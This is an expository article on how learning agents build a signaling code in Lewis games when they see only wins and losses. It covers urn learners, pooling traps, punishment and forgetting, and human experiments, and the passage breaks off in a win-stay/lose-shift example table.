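# Coordination between learning agents when the speaker sees only whether the game was won

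## What a win or a loss tells the speaker and the listener

Cooperating agents often need to share information before they have a common language. One agent, the speaker, knows something that another, the listener, has to act on, such as which of several objects matters. The speaker can send a message, but the two have not agreed on what messages mean, so they have to work out the meanings by trial and error. In the hardest version of the problem, the speaker learns only whether the team won or lost. It cannot tell whether a loss came from a poor message or from the listener misreading a good one, and it cannot rule out that a win was luck.

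Philosophers and game theorists have studied the problem since the 1960s to understand how signals acquire meaning. Researchers who study the evolution of language use it to ask how a community could agree on words with nobody in charge, and computer scientists have trained neural networks on it over the past decade.

### The Lewis signaling game

Most of this work starts from a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In an example with eight closed boxes, one box, the target, holds a prize, and each box is equally likely to be the target. The speaker knows which box is the target and shows the listener one of eight cards marked A to H. The listener sees the card but not the prize, and opens one box. Both players receive 1 point if it holds the prize and 0 otherwise. The letters mean nothing at the start. Over many rounds, the speaker settles on which card to show for each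 target, and the listener settles on which box to open for each card. These two rules together make up a code.

Lewis called a code a signaling system if every target has its own message and the listener always acts correctly. With n targets and n messages there are n! signaling systems, or 2 for two targets and 40,320 for eight. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) gives both codes for two targets: message 0 for target 0 and message 1 for target 1, or the reverse. Both win every round, and nothing in the game favors one over the other. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014), in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, note that when targets, messages and actions are equal in number, signaling systems are the only strict equilibria, meaning the only codes in which a player who changes its rule alone always earns less. A learning pair can still get stuck on a worse code in which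 several targets share a message, which game theorists call pooling.

In many of these studies the agents find their code by reinforcement learning. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The agent then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward in future. Nobody shows it the right action, whereas in supervised learning each example comes with the right answer. When a whole team learns from rewards, its designers often give every member the same one. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this shared reward makes the problem cooperative, though each agent still has to act on its own local view.

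The Lewis game is a very small case of this kind of coordination, with two agents and one point to win. Under the learning rule that Huttegger and colleagues examine, a player needs to observe only its own payoffs and may not even know that anyone else is playing.

### What the players see once the box is open

During a round, the speaker sees the target and the listener sees the message, but neither sees the other's rule. An important difference between experiments is what they reveal afterwards.

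Under outcome-only feedback, both players learn only whether they won. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) built a strict version of this in *Successful Misunderstandings* by placing the players in separate environments. The speaker never observes the listener's action, the listener never observes the state, and both receive the same reward.

A game can tell the speaker only the outcome but also show the listener the right answer. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) train populations of neural networks this way in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*. One agent names an object in a scene and another points to it. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and after a failure the game shows the listener the correct object. The listener can then correct itself directly, but a lost round does not change the speaker, because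 its learning rule multiplies every adjustment by the reward. The researchers chose this bias deliberately, treating the speaker's word as valid and leaving the listener to adapt to it.

The speaker can also see which option the listener chose. Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2016) call this interpretation feedback in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*. In the Naming Game, a model of how a population comes to agree on words, the listener gives this feedback by pointing at its guess.

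Sulik and Lupyan's *Success in Signaling* tested in people whether seeing the guess helps. One player gave a one-word clue, such as "groom", to get a partner to guess a target word, such as "bride". In one condition, the speaker learned the guess and the listener learned the target. In a second, both learned only whether the guess was correct. In the other two, one player received full information and the other received none. Average scores were similar in all four conditions. But on items where the two players' word associations diverged, pairs improved over the session only if the speaker saw the actual guess, not just whether it was correct. Because each item appeared only once, the players were getting better at giving clues in general rather than building a fixed code.

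A graded score replaces the yes or no with a number that can take many values. In *Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the speaker names a number and the reward depends on how well the listener reconstructs it, so a close guess can earn more than a distant one. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), speakers send messages to help a listener answer multiple-choice questions, and their score is the probability the listener assigns to the correct option. A message that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.4 earns a higher score even if the listener's final answer is still wrong.

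The most informative feedback a speaker can get is an error gradient. When engineers train a neural network, they compute for each number inside it which small change would have reduced the error. If the listener is such a network, the computation can continue backwards through the message and into the speaker. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zaiem and Bennequin, 2019) describes a system in which the speaker receives two such corrections, one from the reward and one from the error of the agents who received the message. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) compares a speaker that receives the listener's gradient with one that learns from success alone. The gradient shows the speaker in which direction its message should have changed, but computing it requires access to the listener's internals during training. Toquebiau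 and colleagues deliberately rule this out because people have no such access to one another.

### How many bits a win or a loss carries

One can put a number on the gap between these arrangements. Suppose the players have learned nothing yet and the listener opens a box at random, so that the team wins with probability 1/n. A speaker who sees the listener's choice finds out which of n equally likely things happened, and that is worth log₂ n bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.) A speaker who sees only the outcome gets the answer to a single question, whether the listener picked the target. On average that answer carries h(1/n) bits, where h is the binary entropy:

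h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The sums are the same for the listener, except that the listener knows its own choice and wants to know the target.

| Targets (n) | Bits from a win | Bits from a loss | Average bits from the outcome | Bits from seeing the choice or the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.58 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 10 |

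After a win, the speaker knows exactly which box the listener chose, just as if it had seen the choice. But wins are rare when there are many targets. With 1,024 boxes, the players wait 1,024 rounds on average for their first win, and each loss before then rules out one box. Seeing the listener's choice once gives the speaker about as much information as 900 win-or-loss outcomes.

The row for two targets differs from the others because a loss reveals the right answer as surely as a win does. If there are two boxes and the listener opened the wrong one, the prize is in the other. With three boxes, a loss still leaves two candidates. An experiment with two targets therefore cannot show what agents lose when their feedback is limited to the outcome.

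Even with two boxes, the players can make this inference only if they know which action wins for which target. Kondylidis and colleagues withheld this knowledge from their agents, because otherwise the agents could have inferred what they were not supposed to see. The players must also use the information, and a learner that does nothing after a loss discards the one bit it had.

These figures describe the first rounds. As the pair improves, the outcome becomes more informative for a while. If there are eight boxes and the listener is right half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong boxes, the outcome gives the speaker one bit of information, compared with about 2.4 bits if the speaker could see which box the listener chose.

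The team can win by luck, so a win does not prove that the listener has settled on a rule. Suppose the listener either has settled on opening box 1 for card A or is still guessing at random among n boxes, and the speaker doesn't know which. If the speaker shows A for box 1 and the team wins, the odds in favor of the settled rule go up by a factor of n. That is strong evidence with eight boxes, but with two boxes the odds only double. A win is therefore weakest as evidence in the two-box game, even though a loss in that game lets the speaker work out exactly which box the listener opened.

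The bits in the table measure what the outcome reveals about the partner's choice in one round, but a learner also needs to know whether its own choice made any difference. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) argue that this second question is what makes such learning hard, and that the rarity of reward is secondary. They point out that adding a constant to every reward gives the agent a nonzero number at every step but brings it no closer to knowing what to do. They measure the difficulty by how much information the agent's actions carry about the rewards that follow.

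If the listener guesses without regard to the card, every card wins with probability 1/n, where n is the number of boxes, so a win or a loss doesn't help the speaker choose between cards. Likewise, the outcome doesn't help the listener choose between boxes if the speaker picks cards without regard to the target. Neither player gains by changing first, so learning has to start with a few lucky wins that shift one player's habits enough for the other to respond.

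### Whose fault a lost round is

Credit assignment is the task of working out which agent's action, and which part of it, caused a result. It can go wrong when a team shares a reward. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the example of two agents who collect resources on a grid. Agent A mistakenly walks away from a resource just as agent B picks one up elsewhere. The team's reward goes up, so A learns to walk away from resources. A would avoid this error if it could estimate its own contribution.

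In a signaling game even a perfect estimate of each player's contribution may not settle the matter. The team's chance of winning is

W = (1/n) Σₜ Σₘ S(m | t) · L(t | m)

where S(m | t) is the probability that the speaker sends message m for target t, and L(t | m) is the probability that the listener picks t on receiving m. Every term is a product of something the speaker does and something the listener does. Neither rule has a value until one fixes the other.

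Suppose, in the two-box game, that the speaker shows card A for the left box and card B for the right, while the listener opens the right box on A and the left box on B. They lose every round. In each round, the team would have won if either player alone had acted differently. Counterfactual credit, the difference between the team's result and the result had one agent acted otherwise, therefore assigns the entire loss to each of them. But the loss comes from the combination of their rules, since either rule would work with a partner who used the matching one. If only one player swaps, they win from then on, but if both respond to their losses by swapping, they keep losing.

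A loss is easier to blame on one player when both already share a language, because one can say who strayed from the words' default meanings. Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, ask how two strangers can arrive at compatible rules for picking out one color among several. Calling the intended color "blue" and its rival "purple" is an equilibrium, but so is calling the first "purple" and the second "green", contrary to ordinary usage. In their model, both players look for a code that wins often and stays close to the default meanings. Cards marked A to H have no default meanings, and neither do the invented symbols in most neural network experiments, so the players need another way to settle on a code. One way is to leave the speaker unchanged after a loss, as Toquebiau and colleagues do.

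### Long messages and partners who keep learning

Learning agents must also assign credit to the right moments. A chess player who receives +1 at the end of a game earned it with earlier moves as well as the last one. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes its statement of the problem from Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions".

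The same difficulty arises within a single turn when a message has several symbols. The speaker in Capone's experiments writes eight symbols from an alphabet of thirty-two, which allows about 1.1 trillion messages. A single reward can only strengthen or weaken the message as a whole. If the first two symbols helped and the other six were noise, the speaker still learns to repeat all eight after a win.

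Language models trained on final outcomes face this problem on a larger scale. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for this kind of training, in which one answer may run from about 500 tokens (pieces of words) to more than 30,000. The simplest methods give every token the same credit, which is crude but works for shorter answers. When a model acts over dozens of turns, these methods penalize the correct steps after an early mistake as much as the mistake itself.

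The remaining difficulty is that the partner is learning too. In Maisonhaute and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example, paper is the best reply to an opponent who always plays rock, but only until the opponent changes strategy. To the learner, the environment seems to change, because the same action in the same situation starts to produce different rewards.

Even when the agents cooperate, one agent's learning can invalidate what the other has learned. Suppose the speaker has found that card C usually leads the listener to open box 5. Meanwhile, the listener has lost several rounds in which the speaker used C for other boxes, and it now opens box 2 instead. The speaker's record of wins with C is out of date, but the speaker sees only a string of losses. The problem gets worse the less the agents know about each other's policies, and they know very little under outcome-only feedback.

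Experimenters can remove some of these difficulties. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* freezes the listener that scores the messages, so the speakers have a fixed partner to learn from, though they still have to divide the credit among themselves. A Lewis game with one card per round has no credit problem within the message. But the two players still adjust to each other at the same time based on one shared number, and that alone is enough to make simple learners fail once there are more than two boxes.

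## Urn learners in a signaling game with two, three and more states

The simplest learner that researchers have tried on the Lewis game stores its experience as balls in urns. The speaker has one urn for each target, filled with balls labeled with messages. The listener has one urn for each message, filled with balls labeled with actions. At the start, every urn holds one ball of each kind. The speaker sees the target, draws a ball at random from that target's urn, and sends the message on the ball. The listener then draws a ball at random from the urn for that message and takes the action on the ball. Both players put their balls back. If they won, each also adds another ball of the kind it drew to the same urn. If they lost, they change nothing.

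*The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) traces the rule to the psychologist Richard Herrnstein. Under his matching law, people choose an action in proportion to the rewards it has brought them so far.

Suppose there are two boxes, left and right, and two cards, A and B. In round 1 the prize is in the left box, the speaker draws A, the listener draws left, and they win. In round 2 the prize is in the right box, and the speaker draws A again, from its urn for the right box. The listener's urn for A now holds two balls for left and one for right, and the listener draws left, so they lose. In round 3 the prize is in the right box again, the speaker draws B, the listener draws right, and they win.

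| | Speaker's urn for left | Speaker's urn for right | Listener's urn for A | Listener's urn for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 1 left, 1 right | 1 left, 1 right |
| After round 1 (win) | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 2 left, 1 right | 1 left, 1 right |
| After round 2 (loss) | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 2 left, 1 right | 1 left, 1 right |
| After round 3 (win) | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 2 B | 2 left, 1 right | 1 left, 2 right |

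Before the first round, the pair has a 50% chance of winning. After round 1, the chance is 61% when the prize is on the left but 42% when it is on the right, because the listener is now more likely to choose the left box than the right when it sees A. After round 3, the chance is 5/9, or 56%, for either box.

The rule weakly favors giving each box its own card. After round 1, when the prize is on the right, the pair wins with card A with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and with card B with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The next win on the right is therefore more likely to come from card B. Card A can still win there by chance, and early wins affect later choices much more than late wins do. In an urn with one ball of each kind, a single win raises the chance of repeating the winning choice from 1/2 to 2/3. In an urn with 500 of each, it raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.5005.

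### Two equally likely targets

With two equally likely targets, the weak preference is enough for the pair to learn to coordinate. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that the share of rounds the pair wins tends to 1 with probability 1, and that the pair ends up in each of the two signaling systems with probability 1/2. The result is not obvious, because a pair choosing entirely at random is also in equilibrium.

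The proof starts from a fact visible in the table. Both players add balls after the same rounds, so the number of A balls in the speaker's urn for left always equals the number of left balls in the listener's urn for A. Four numbers therefore describe the whole state of the game. Let x with the subscript LA be the A balls in the speaker's urn for left as a share of all the speaker's balls, and define the other three shares in the same way. The key quantity is

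Q = x_LA · x_RB − x_LB · x_RA

Q is zero when the speaker's two urns hold A and B in the same proportions, so that the card carries no information about the box. The chance of winning the next round works out as

1/2 + Q² / 2D

where D is the product of four shares: those of the speaker's balls that lie in its left urn and in its right urn, and those that are A balls and B balls. After round 3 above, Q is 1/12 and D is 1/16, which gives 5/9 again. The pair never does worse than a coin flip, and it does better whenever Q differs from zero.

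Argiento and colleagues showed that, on average, each round moves Q further from zero, whether Q is positive or negative. If Q is exactly zero, the randomness of the draws moves it away. The pair therefore cannot settle on a code that conveys no information, and the only other resting points are the two signaling systems.

The theorem describes play over infinitely many rounds. To see how long learning takes in practice, Barrett (*Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, 2006) simulated 1,000 pairs for a million rounds each. Typical pairs won more than 99.9% of their rounds. Three pairs had won less than 80% after a million rounds, but they too later found a signaling system.

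### The two-thirds trap

With more than two targets, some pairs never learn to coordinate reliably. Barrett ran the same rule with three, four and eight equally likely targets and as many messages, again for a million rounds, and counted a run as a failure if the pair had won fewer than 80% of its rounds. The failure rate was 0.096 with three targets, 0.219 with four and 0.594 with eight. With four targets, 95% of runs counted as failures after 1,000 rounds, 32% after 10,000 and 22% after a million. Playing longer than that helped little, as 19 out of 100 runs still counted as failures after 100 million rounds.

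The threshold works well for three and four targets, where failed runs ended near 2/3 and 3/4 respectively. It fits eight targets less well, because a pair that has merged two of the eight wins 7/8 of the time and would pass. The 59.4% figure exactly matches the share of eight-target runs that ended below 7/8 in Barrett's breakdown, so it seems to count every run that fell short of a signaling system, including the nearly perfect ones. Only 4.6% of these runs won less than three quarters of their rounds. As targets are added, failures become more common but typically milder.

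One of Barrett's three-target runs shows what a failure looks like from the inside. Call the targets boxes 1 to 3 and the messages cards A to C. After a million rounds the speaker's urns held these balls:

| Speaker's urn | Card A | Card B | Card C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 186,293 | 3 | 146,829 |
| Box 2 | 1 | 206,214 | 1 |
| Box 3 | 2 | 126,805 | 1 |

The listener's urns hold the same numbers, read down the columns. The speaker shows card A 56% of the time and card C 44% for box 1, and the listener opens box 1 on either card. The speaker shows card B for both box 2 and box 3, and the listener opens box 2 about 62% of the time and box 3 about 38% when it sees B.

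Box 1 wins every time. If q is the probability that the listener opens box 2 on card B, then box 2 wins with probability q and box 3 with probability 1 − q. The average over three equally likely boxes is

(1/3) · (1 + q + (1 − q)) = 2/3

The result does not depend on q, because the listener loses on one box whatever it gains on the other. It also does not depend on how the speaker divides box 1 between A and C. In this run the pair won 666,140 of its million rounds.

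Neither player can do better by changing alone. If the speaker started showing C for box 3, the listener would open box 1 and lose, and success would fall to about 54%. If the listener started opening box 3 on C, it would lose the 44% of box 1 rounds in which the speaker shows C, and success would fall to about 52%. Barrett and Zollman describe a similar case in which all the mixtures are even. There, a speaker who switches alone to a separate card for each box lowers the pair's success from 2/3 to 1/2. To improve, the speaker must reserve card C for box 3 while the listener learns to open box 3 on C, but neither can see that the other must also change.

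Both changes are very unlikely to happen together by chance. When the prize is in box 3, the speaker draws C with probability 1 in 126,808, and the listener then draws box 3 with probability 1 in 146,831. Both happen in about one in 19 billion such rounds, and that would add just one ball to each urn.

### Which codes the urns can end in

Simulations cannot show whether a pair is stuck for good or merely very slow. Argiento and colleagues thought slowness might explain the three-target failures, and left open whether learners could end in such a code. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2018) proved that they can. It also showed that, for any number of targets and messages, the pair's chance of winning rises on average from round to round and settles at some limit, and it described a family of codes that the urns reach with positive probability.

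The family can be described by drawing a line between each target and message whose pairing goes on winning forever. The lines divide the targets and messages into connected groups. Urn learners have a positive probability of ending in a code if every target and every message has at least one line, and every group contains either a single target or a single message. In Barrett's example, box 1 forms one group with cards A and C, and card B forms another with boxes 2 and 3.

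The success rate of any code in this family is the number of groups divided by n, the number of equally likely targets. In a group with one target and several messages, the players always win when that target comes up, so the group adds 1/n to the success rate. In a group with one message and several targets, the listener's probabilities of guessing each target sum to 1, as with q and 1 − q above, so the group also adds 1/n.

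This explains why two targets are a special case. When two targets share a message, another message is left over, and it has to belong to a further target. With two targets there is no further target, so the only codes in the family are the two signaling systems. With three targets, a code can have three groups or two, which gives success rates of 1 or 2/3. The worst code wins half the time with four targets and a quarter of the time with eight.

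Barrett never saw four-target learners settle at a success rate of 1/2, and conjectured that urn learners with at least as many messages as targets never end below that rate. The theorem disproves this conjecture for five or more targets, but it does not give the probability of ending below 1/2. None of Barrett's 1,000 runs with eight targets ended below 1/2, so codes that bad are probably rare.

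Splitting the speaker's job in two makes the trap only slightly more common. In one of Barrett's variants, two speakers see which of four targets is correct, and each sends a 0 or a 1 without knowing what the other sent. All three players add balls after a win. On successful runs they develop a two-digit code, where 00 might stand for one target and 01 for another. The failure rate was 0.269, compared with 0.219 for a single speaker with four messages, even though the two speakers couldn't tell which of them had caused a loss.

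### Rare targets

Urn learners do worse when some targets come up more often than others. Barrett ran three-target games with different frequencies, 100 runs for each:

| Frequencies of the three targets | Runs that reached a signaling system | Success rate of the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% | 2/3 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% | 0.7 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% | 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% | 0.8 (80% of runs) or 0.6 (8%) |
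| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% | 0.9 (63% of runs) or 0.8 (37%) |

In the most lopsided game, a listener who ignores the cards and always opens the common box wins 80% of rounds, and 37 runs ended at that rate. Giving a rare box its own card would add only ten percentage points. The simple rule changes nothing after a loss, so it can't respond to the missing ten points, and a pair that wins often enough keeps reinforcing what it already does. An 80% success threshold would be useless here because a pair can reach it without communicating.

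Even the two-target theorem depends on the targets being equally frequent. In simulations by Argiento and colleagues, when one of the two targets was more frequent, the listener sometimes ended up always choosing it. Huttegger and colleagues report the same outcome in an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread through a large population.

### Spare messages and punishment

The simplest remedy is to give the agents more messages. In batches of 200 runs with three targets, Barrett found failure rates of 0.120 with three messages, 0.015 with four and zero with five. With four targets the rates were 0.185, 0.030 and 0.015 for four, five and six messages. A spare message can come to stand for a target that would otherwise have to share one. The drawback is that several messages end up meaning the same thing. The trap also remains possible, because the codes that Hu and colleagues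 describe include pooled ones for any number of spare messages. The zero for five messages therefore means that the trap is rare.

When there were fewer messages than targets, runs almost always reached the best possible success rate. With three targets and two messages, all 200 runs reached 2/3. With four targets and three messages, all but one reached 3/4.

A second remedy uses the information in a loss, which the simple rule throws away. Barrett let players remove balls of the kind they had drawn after a loss, as long as at least one ball of each kind remained. The table shows how well different combinations worked over 1,000 runs of a million rounds:

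| Balls added after a win / removed after a loss | Four targets: runs above 80% success | Eight targets: runs at 87.5% success or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 78.1% | 40.6% |
| 4 / 1 | 89.1% | not reported |
| 3 / 1 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| 2 / 1 | 96.0% | 88.8% |
| 1 / 1 | 99.2% | 18.5% |
| 1 / 2 | 76.0% | not reported |

If players add *a* balls after a win and remove *r* after a loss, a choice gains balls on average only if it wins more than *r*/(*a* + *r*) of the time. In the three-box trap, the speaker's habit of showing card B for box 3 wins 38% of the time. Under the simple rule, the habit keeps growing because losses remove no balls. If players add one ball after a win and remove one after a loss, the habit must win more than half the time to grow, so it shrinks, and the speaker starts trying other cards for box 3.

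The same arithmetic explains the collapse at eight targets. Players who know nothing win one round in eight. If a loss removes as many balls as a win adds, they remove balls far more often than they add them, and most habits disappear before the partner can respond. In 19.5% of those runs the pair won fewer than half its rounds, which never happened without punishment. Adding two balls after a win and removing one after a loss lowers the win rate at which additions balance removals to a third, and this worked best of the settings that Barrett tried with eight targets. A designer would therefore have to tune the penalty to the number of targets, which the players may not know.

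### Forgetting

Players can also escape the trap if old successes gradually lose influence. After every round, Barrett multiplied the weight of each kind of ball by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2. All 100 runs with three, four and eight targets then moved toward perfect signaling. In the four-target game, a third of runs were still failing after 100,000 rounds and none after 200,000. Learning took longer with factors between 0.95 and 1.05. After 200,000 rounds, 15% of runs were still failing, but none of 100 runs was still failing after ten million.

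The size of the disturbance matters because the urns keep filling. Adding noise to the speaker's messages did not help, since a few odd messages hardly change an urn with 100,000 balls. Applying a random factor to the whole urn produces a change that grows with the urn.

Barrett and Zollman tested forgetting more systematically, using rules from psychology and game theory. Under one rule, players discount their past experience by a fixed fraction each round and judge each payoff against what they have come to expect. With three states occurring at frequencies of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and a discount of 0.1% per round, 36% of runs failed to reach 93% success. With a discount of 1%, none failed, and the average success rate was 98.6%. Heavier forgetting also kept players from getting stuck with a poor code, but a discount of 30% lowered the average to 93.7% because players lost some of the experience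 they needed to keep a good one.

A second rule averages each new payoff with the old weight and then favors choices with higher weights, to a degree the researchers can set. When players favored them only mildly, none of the 1,000 runs at any setting came close to a signaling system within 10,000 rounds. When players favored them strongly and gave most weight to recent rounds, all of the runs came close. Forgetting was therefore not enough in that model without a strong preference for the higher-weighted choices. Barrett and Zollman proved that an even more forgetful rule, which repeats a choice after a win and picks at random after a loss, always reaches a signaling system, though a single error can then undo it.

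### Groups of learners and three requirements

Spike and colleagues studied what a group, rather than two players with fixed roles, needs to learn a shared code. They rebuilt several published models of learned signaling on one urn design. Ten agents took turns as speaker and listener, with five meanings and five signals. None of the 10,000 runs with plain urn learning reached a perfect code within 20,000 interactions, and few reached 95% accuracy.

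They then added one change at a time. Limiting each agent to 35 remembered associations, with a random old one deleted whenever a new one came in, reliably led to a perfect code, and replacing old agents with new ones did too. When both speaker and listener removed an association after a loss, the group usually reached a perfect code. It always did when only the listener learned, from both wins and losses. In Toquebiau and colleagues' networks, too, only the listener adapts after a loss.

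Spike and colleagues conclude that for agents to learn signaling, listeners must get some information about what the speaker meant, the system must favor unambiguous signals, and agents must lose some of their old information. Plain urn learning meets the first two conditions. After a win, the listener knows what the speaker meant, and ambiguous associations grow more slowly because they win less often. But the agents never lose information, so ambiguous associations from the first rounds stay in their urns.

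They also found that wins alone gave the listener enough information about the speaker's meaning, though learning was slower than when the speaker always revealed it. The speaker did not need to see the listener's guess unless speakers were the only ones learning. The number of interactions needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the group and with the square of the number of meanings and signals. Frequencies like those of words in natural language, where a few items are very common, made learning about one and a half to three times slower. This slowdown is mild compared with the damage in Barrett's unequal games, where the players could not forget.

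### A rule that makes targets compete for messages

In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (2025), Shearer addresses pooling without removing any balls. The speaker has one urn per message, filled with balls that stand for targets. When it sees a target, it draws one ball from each urn in a fixed order until a ball matches the target, then sends that urn's message. If no ball matches, it stays silent and the round ends without a reward. The listener has one urn per action and draws in the same way until a ball matches the message, then takes that urn's action. After a win, each player adds a ball to the urn it used.

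In the ordinary scheme, boxes 2 and 3 have separate urns, so card B can dominate both. In Shearer's scheme, balls for both boxes go into the urn for card B. If that urn fills with balls for box 2, then when the target is box 3 the speaker rarely draws a matching ball and usually moves on to the next card. With only one card, ordinary urn learners use it for every box, while Shearer's speaker comes to use it for one box and stays silent for the rest, which leaves the other boxes free for a new card.

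Shearer states that the rule almost surely reaches a signaling system for any number of targets and any frequencies. The printed proof covers only two targets, with a remark that the general case follows in the same way with more terms. It also assumes that every urn ends up dominated by one kind of ball or without that kind. The proof therefore rules out settling on a fixed pooled code, but leaves open whether the rule always settles. The simulations partly fill this gap. With five targets, one of which came up in only 1.3% of rounds, 99.1% of 10,000 runs had reached more than a 99.9% chance of winning a round after ten million rounds.

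If the result holds in general, agents do not strictly need to lose information, at least when there are only two of them. Adding balls for one target dilutes the others in the same urn, which serves the same purpose as removing balls did for Barrett's players. Under this rule, players do worse at the start because they often stay silent or do nothing. With three targets and one ball of each kind in every urn, they win about one round in six, while ordinary urn learners win one in three. Shearer also concedes that staying silent is not, strictly speaking, a move in Lewis's game.

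## People and language models that build a code while playing

Urn learners start with no links between messages and meanings, and they need thousands of rounds to form them. People start with a better guess because they can think about how a partner will interpret a message. To improve on that guess, they may still need to see more than whether the game was won.

### Seeing the partner's guess

Sulik and Lupyan's word game had two kinds of target words, which Nedergaard and Smith (2024) illustrate in *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?* with "day" and "dolphin". Most people associate "day" with "night" and "night" with "day", so a speaker who gives the first clue that comes to mind will usually succeed. "Dolphin" makes people think of "mammal", but "mammal" makes them think of "animal". To convey "dolphin", speakers have to set aside their own first association and work out what each clue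 would make the listener think of.

Sulik and Lupyan's pairs improved during the session on words like "day" whatever feedback they got, but improved on words like "dolphin" only if the speaker saw the listener's guess. A likely reason is that a speaker who sees the guess "animal" learns that the clue was too broad, whereas a speaker who learns only that the guess failed has thousands of possible guesses to consider.

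The evidence is thin, however, because Sulik and Lupyan published the experiment as a two-page conference abstract that doesn't give the number of pairs or the size of the improvement. Their longer journal article, *Perspective taking in a novel signaling task*, covers an earlier version of the game in which players got no feedback. In that version, speakers mostly gave the first clue that came to mind, but they chose better from a short list. Given five possible clues for "bank", for example, they could pick "teller" over "money".

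Nedergaard and Smith ran the closest follow-up, three experiments in which both players saw the target and the guess after every trial. In the first, 20 pairs worked through up to 120 words each and did not improve. In the second, the researchers chose words for which a good clue existed, and after a failure the screen also showed the best clue and the word that the speaker's clue most often brings to mind. Clues improved slightly, but in the 2020 version of the paper Nedergaard and Smith attribute this to speakers discovering that rarer words make better clues, not to a better grasp of the partner's view. The third experiment used the richer feedback with the words from the first, and again the players did not improve.

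These results weaken the case that seeing the guess is enough, but the two studies differ in several ways. Nedergaard and Smith's players swapped roles and could not see each other, while Sulik and Lupyan's played face to face and might have learned to hint at a clue with their expressions. Nedergaard and Smith did not test feedback limited to the outcome, so the finding that speakers need to know more than whether the guess was right still rests on the short abstract.

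### Strangers in a laboratory signaling game

In *How signaling conventions are established*, Cochran and Barrett (2020) had people play a Lewis game in which they had to attach symbols with no obvious meaning to targets through repeated play. They ran sixteen sessions, each with six speakers and six listeners. Every round, the computer paired each speaker with a random listener, and neither knew who the other was. A game usually lasted 60 rounds. The researchers shuffled the order of the buttons so that the layout could not serve as a hint. Players earned $4 for a win and $1 for a loss in two randomly chosen rounds of each game.

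| Targets | Messages | Sessions | Sessions that came close to the best possible code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 3 |

After each round, both players saw the target, the message, the listener's action and whether they had won. In the games with two targets, this full feedback gave them no more information than the outcome alone, because a loss already reveals the right answer. It gave them more only in the game with three targets and two messages. People did worst in that game, probably because even with the best code players lose a third of the rounds, and they could not tell an unavoidable loss from a mistake. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people cope with outcome-only feedback when there are three or more targets.

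People learned about a hundred times faster than simulated urn learners in the same set-up. After a first win in the game with two targets and two messages, an urn learner repeats the winning choice two thirds of the time when the same situation comes up again, while about 90% of the human players repeated it. People typically abandoned a choice after a few losses in a row, even if it had won many times before, whereas simple urn learners change nothing after a loss.

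Extra messages slowed people down, while simulated urn learners in the same two-target game learned fastest with four messages. With six messages, each came up less often, and listeners sometimes forgot what a rare message meant after interpreting it correctly. Most speakers settled on one message per target, but different speakers chose different ones, so listeners had to remember several messages for the same target.

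### Win-stay/lose-shift with inertia

Cochran and Barrett found that a rule called win-stay/lose-shift with inertia fitted this behavior better than urn learning. Each speaker has one current message for each target, and each listener has one current action for each message. Players keep a choice that wins, and count consecutive losses for each target or message. When the count reaches a number called the player's inertia, the player switches to a different choice at random and restarts the count. With an inertia of 1, a player switches after every loss, which is plain win-stay/lose-shift.

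In an example with three boxes and three cards, the speaker shows card A for box 1 and card B for both box 2 and box 3. The listener opens box 1 on A, box 2 on B and box 1 on C, which the speaker never shows. The pair wins two thirds of its rounds, as in the trap where urn learners get stuck. The speaker has an inertia of 3 and the listener an inertia of 2. The table leaves out rounds with the prize in box 1, which the pair always wins and which change nothing.

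| Round | Prize in | Card | Box opened | Speaker's losses in a row for box 3 | Listener's losses in a row for the card | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Box 3 | B | 2 (loss) | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Box 2 | B | 2 (win) | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| 3 | Box 3 | B | 2 (loss) | 2 | 1 | Nothing |
| 4 | Box 2 | B | 2 (win) | 2 | 0 | Nothing |
| 5 | Box 3 | B | 2 (loss) | 3 | 1 | Speaker switches to card C for box 3 |
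| 6 | Box 3 | C | 1 (loss) | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| 7 | Box 3 | C | 1 (loss) | 2 | 2 | Listener switches to box 3 for card C |
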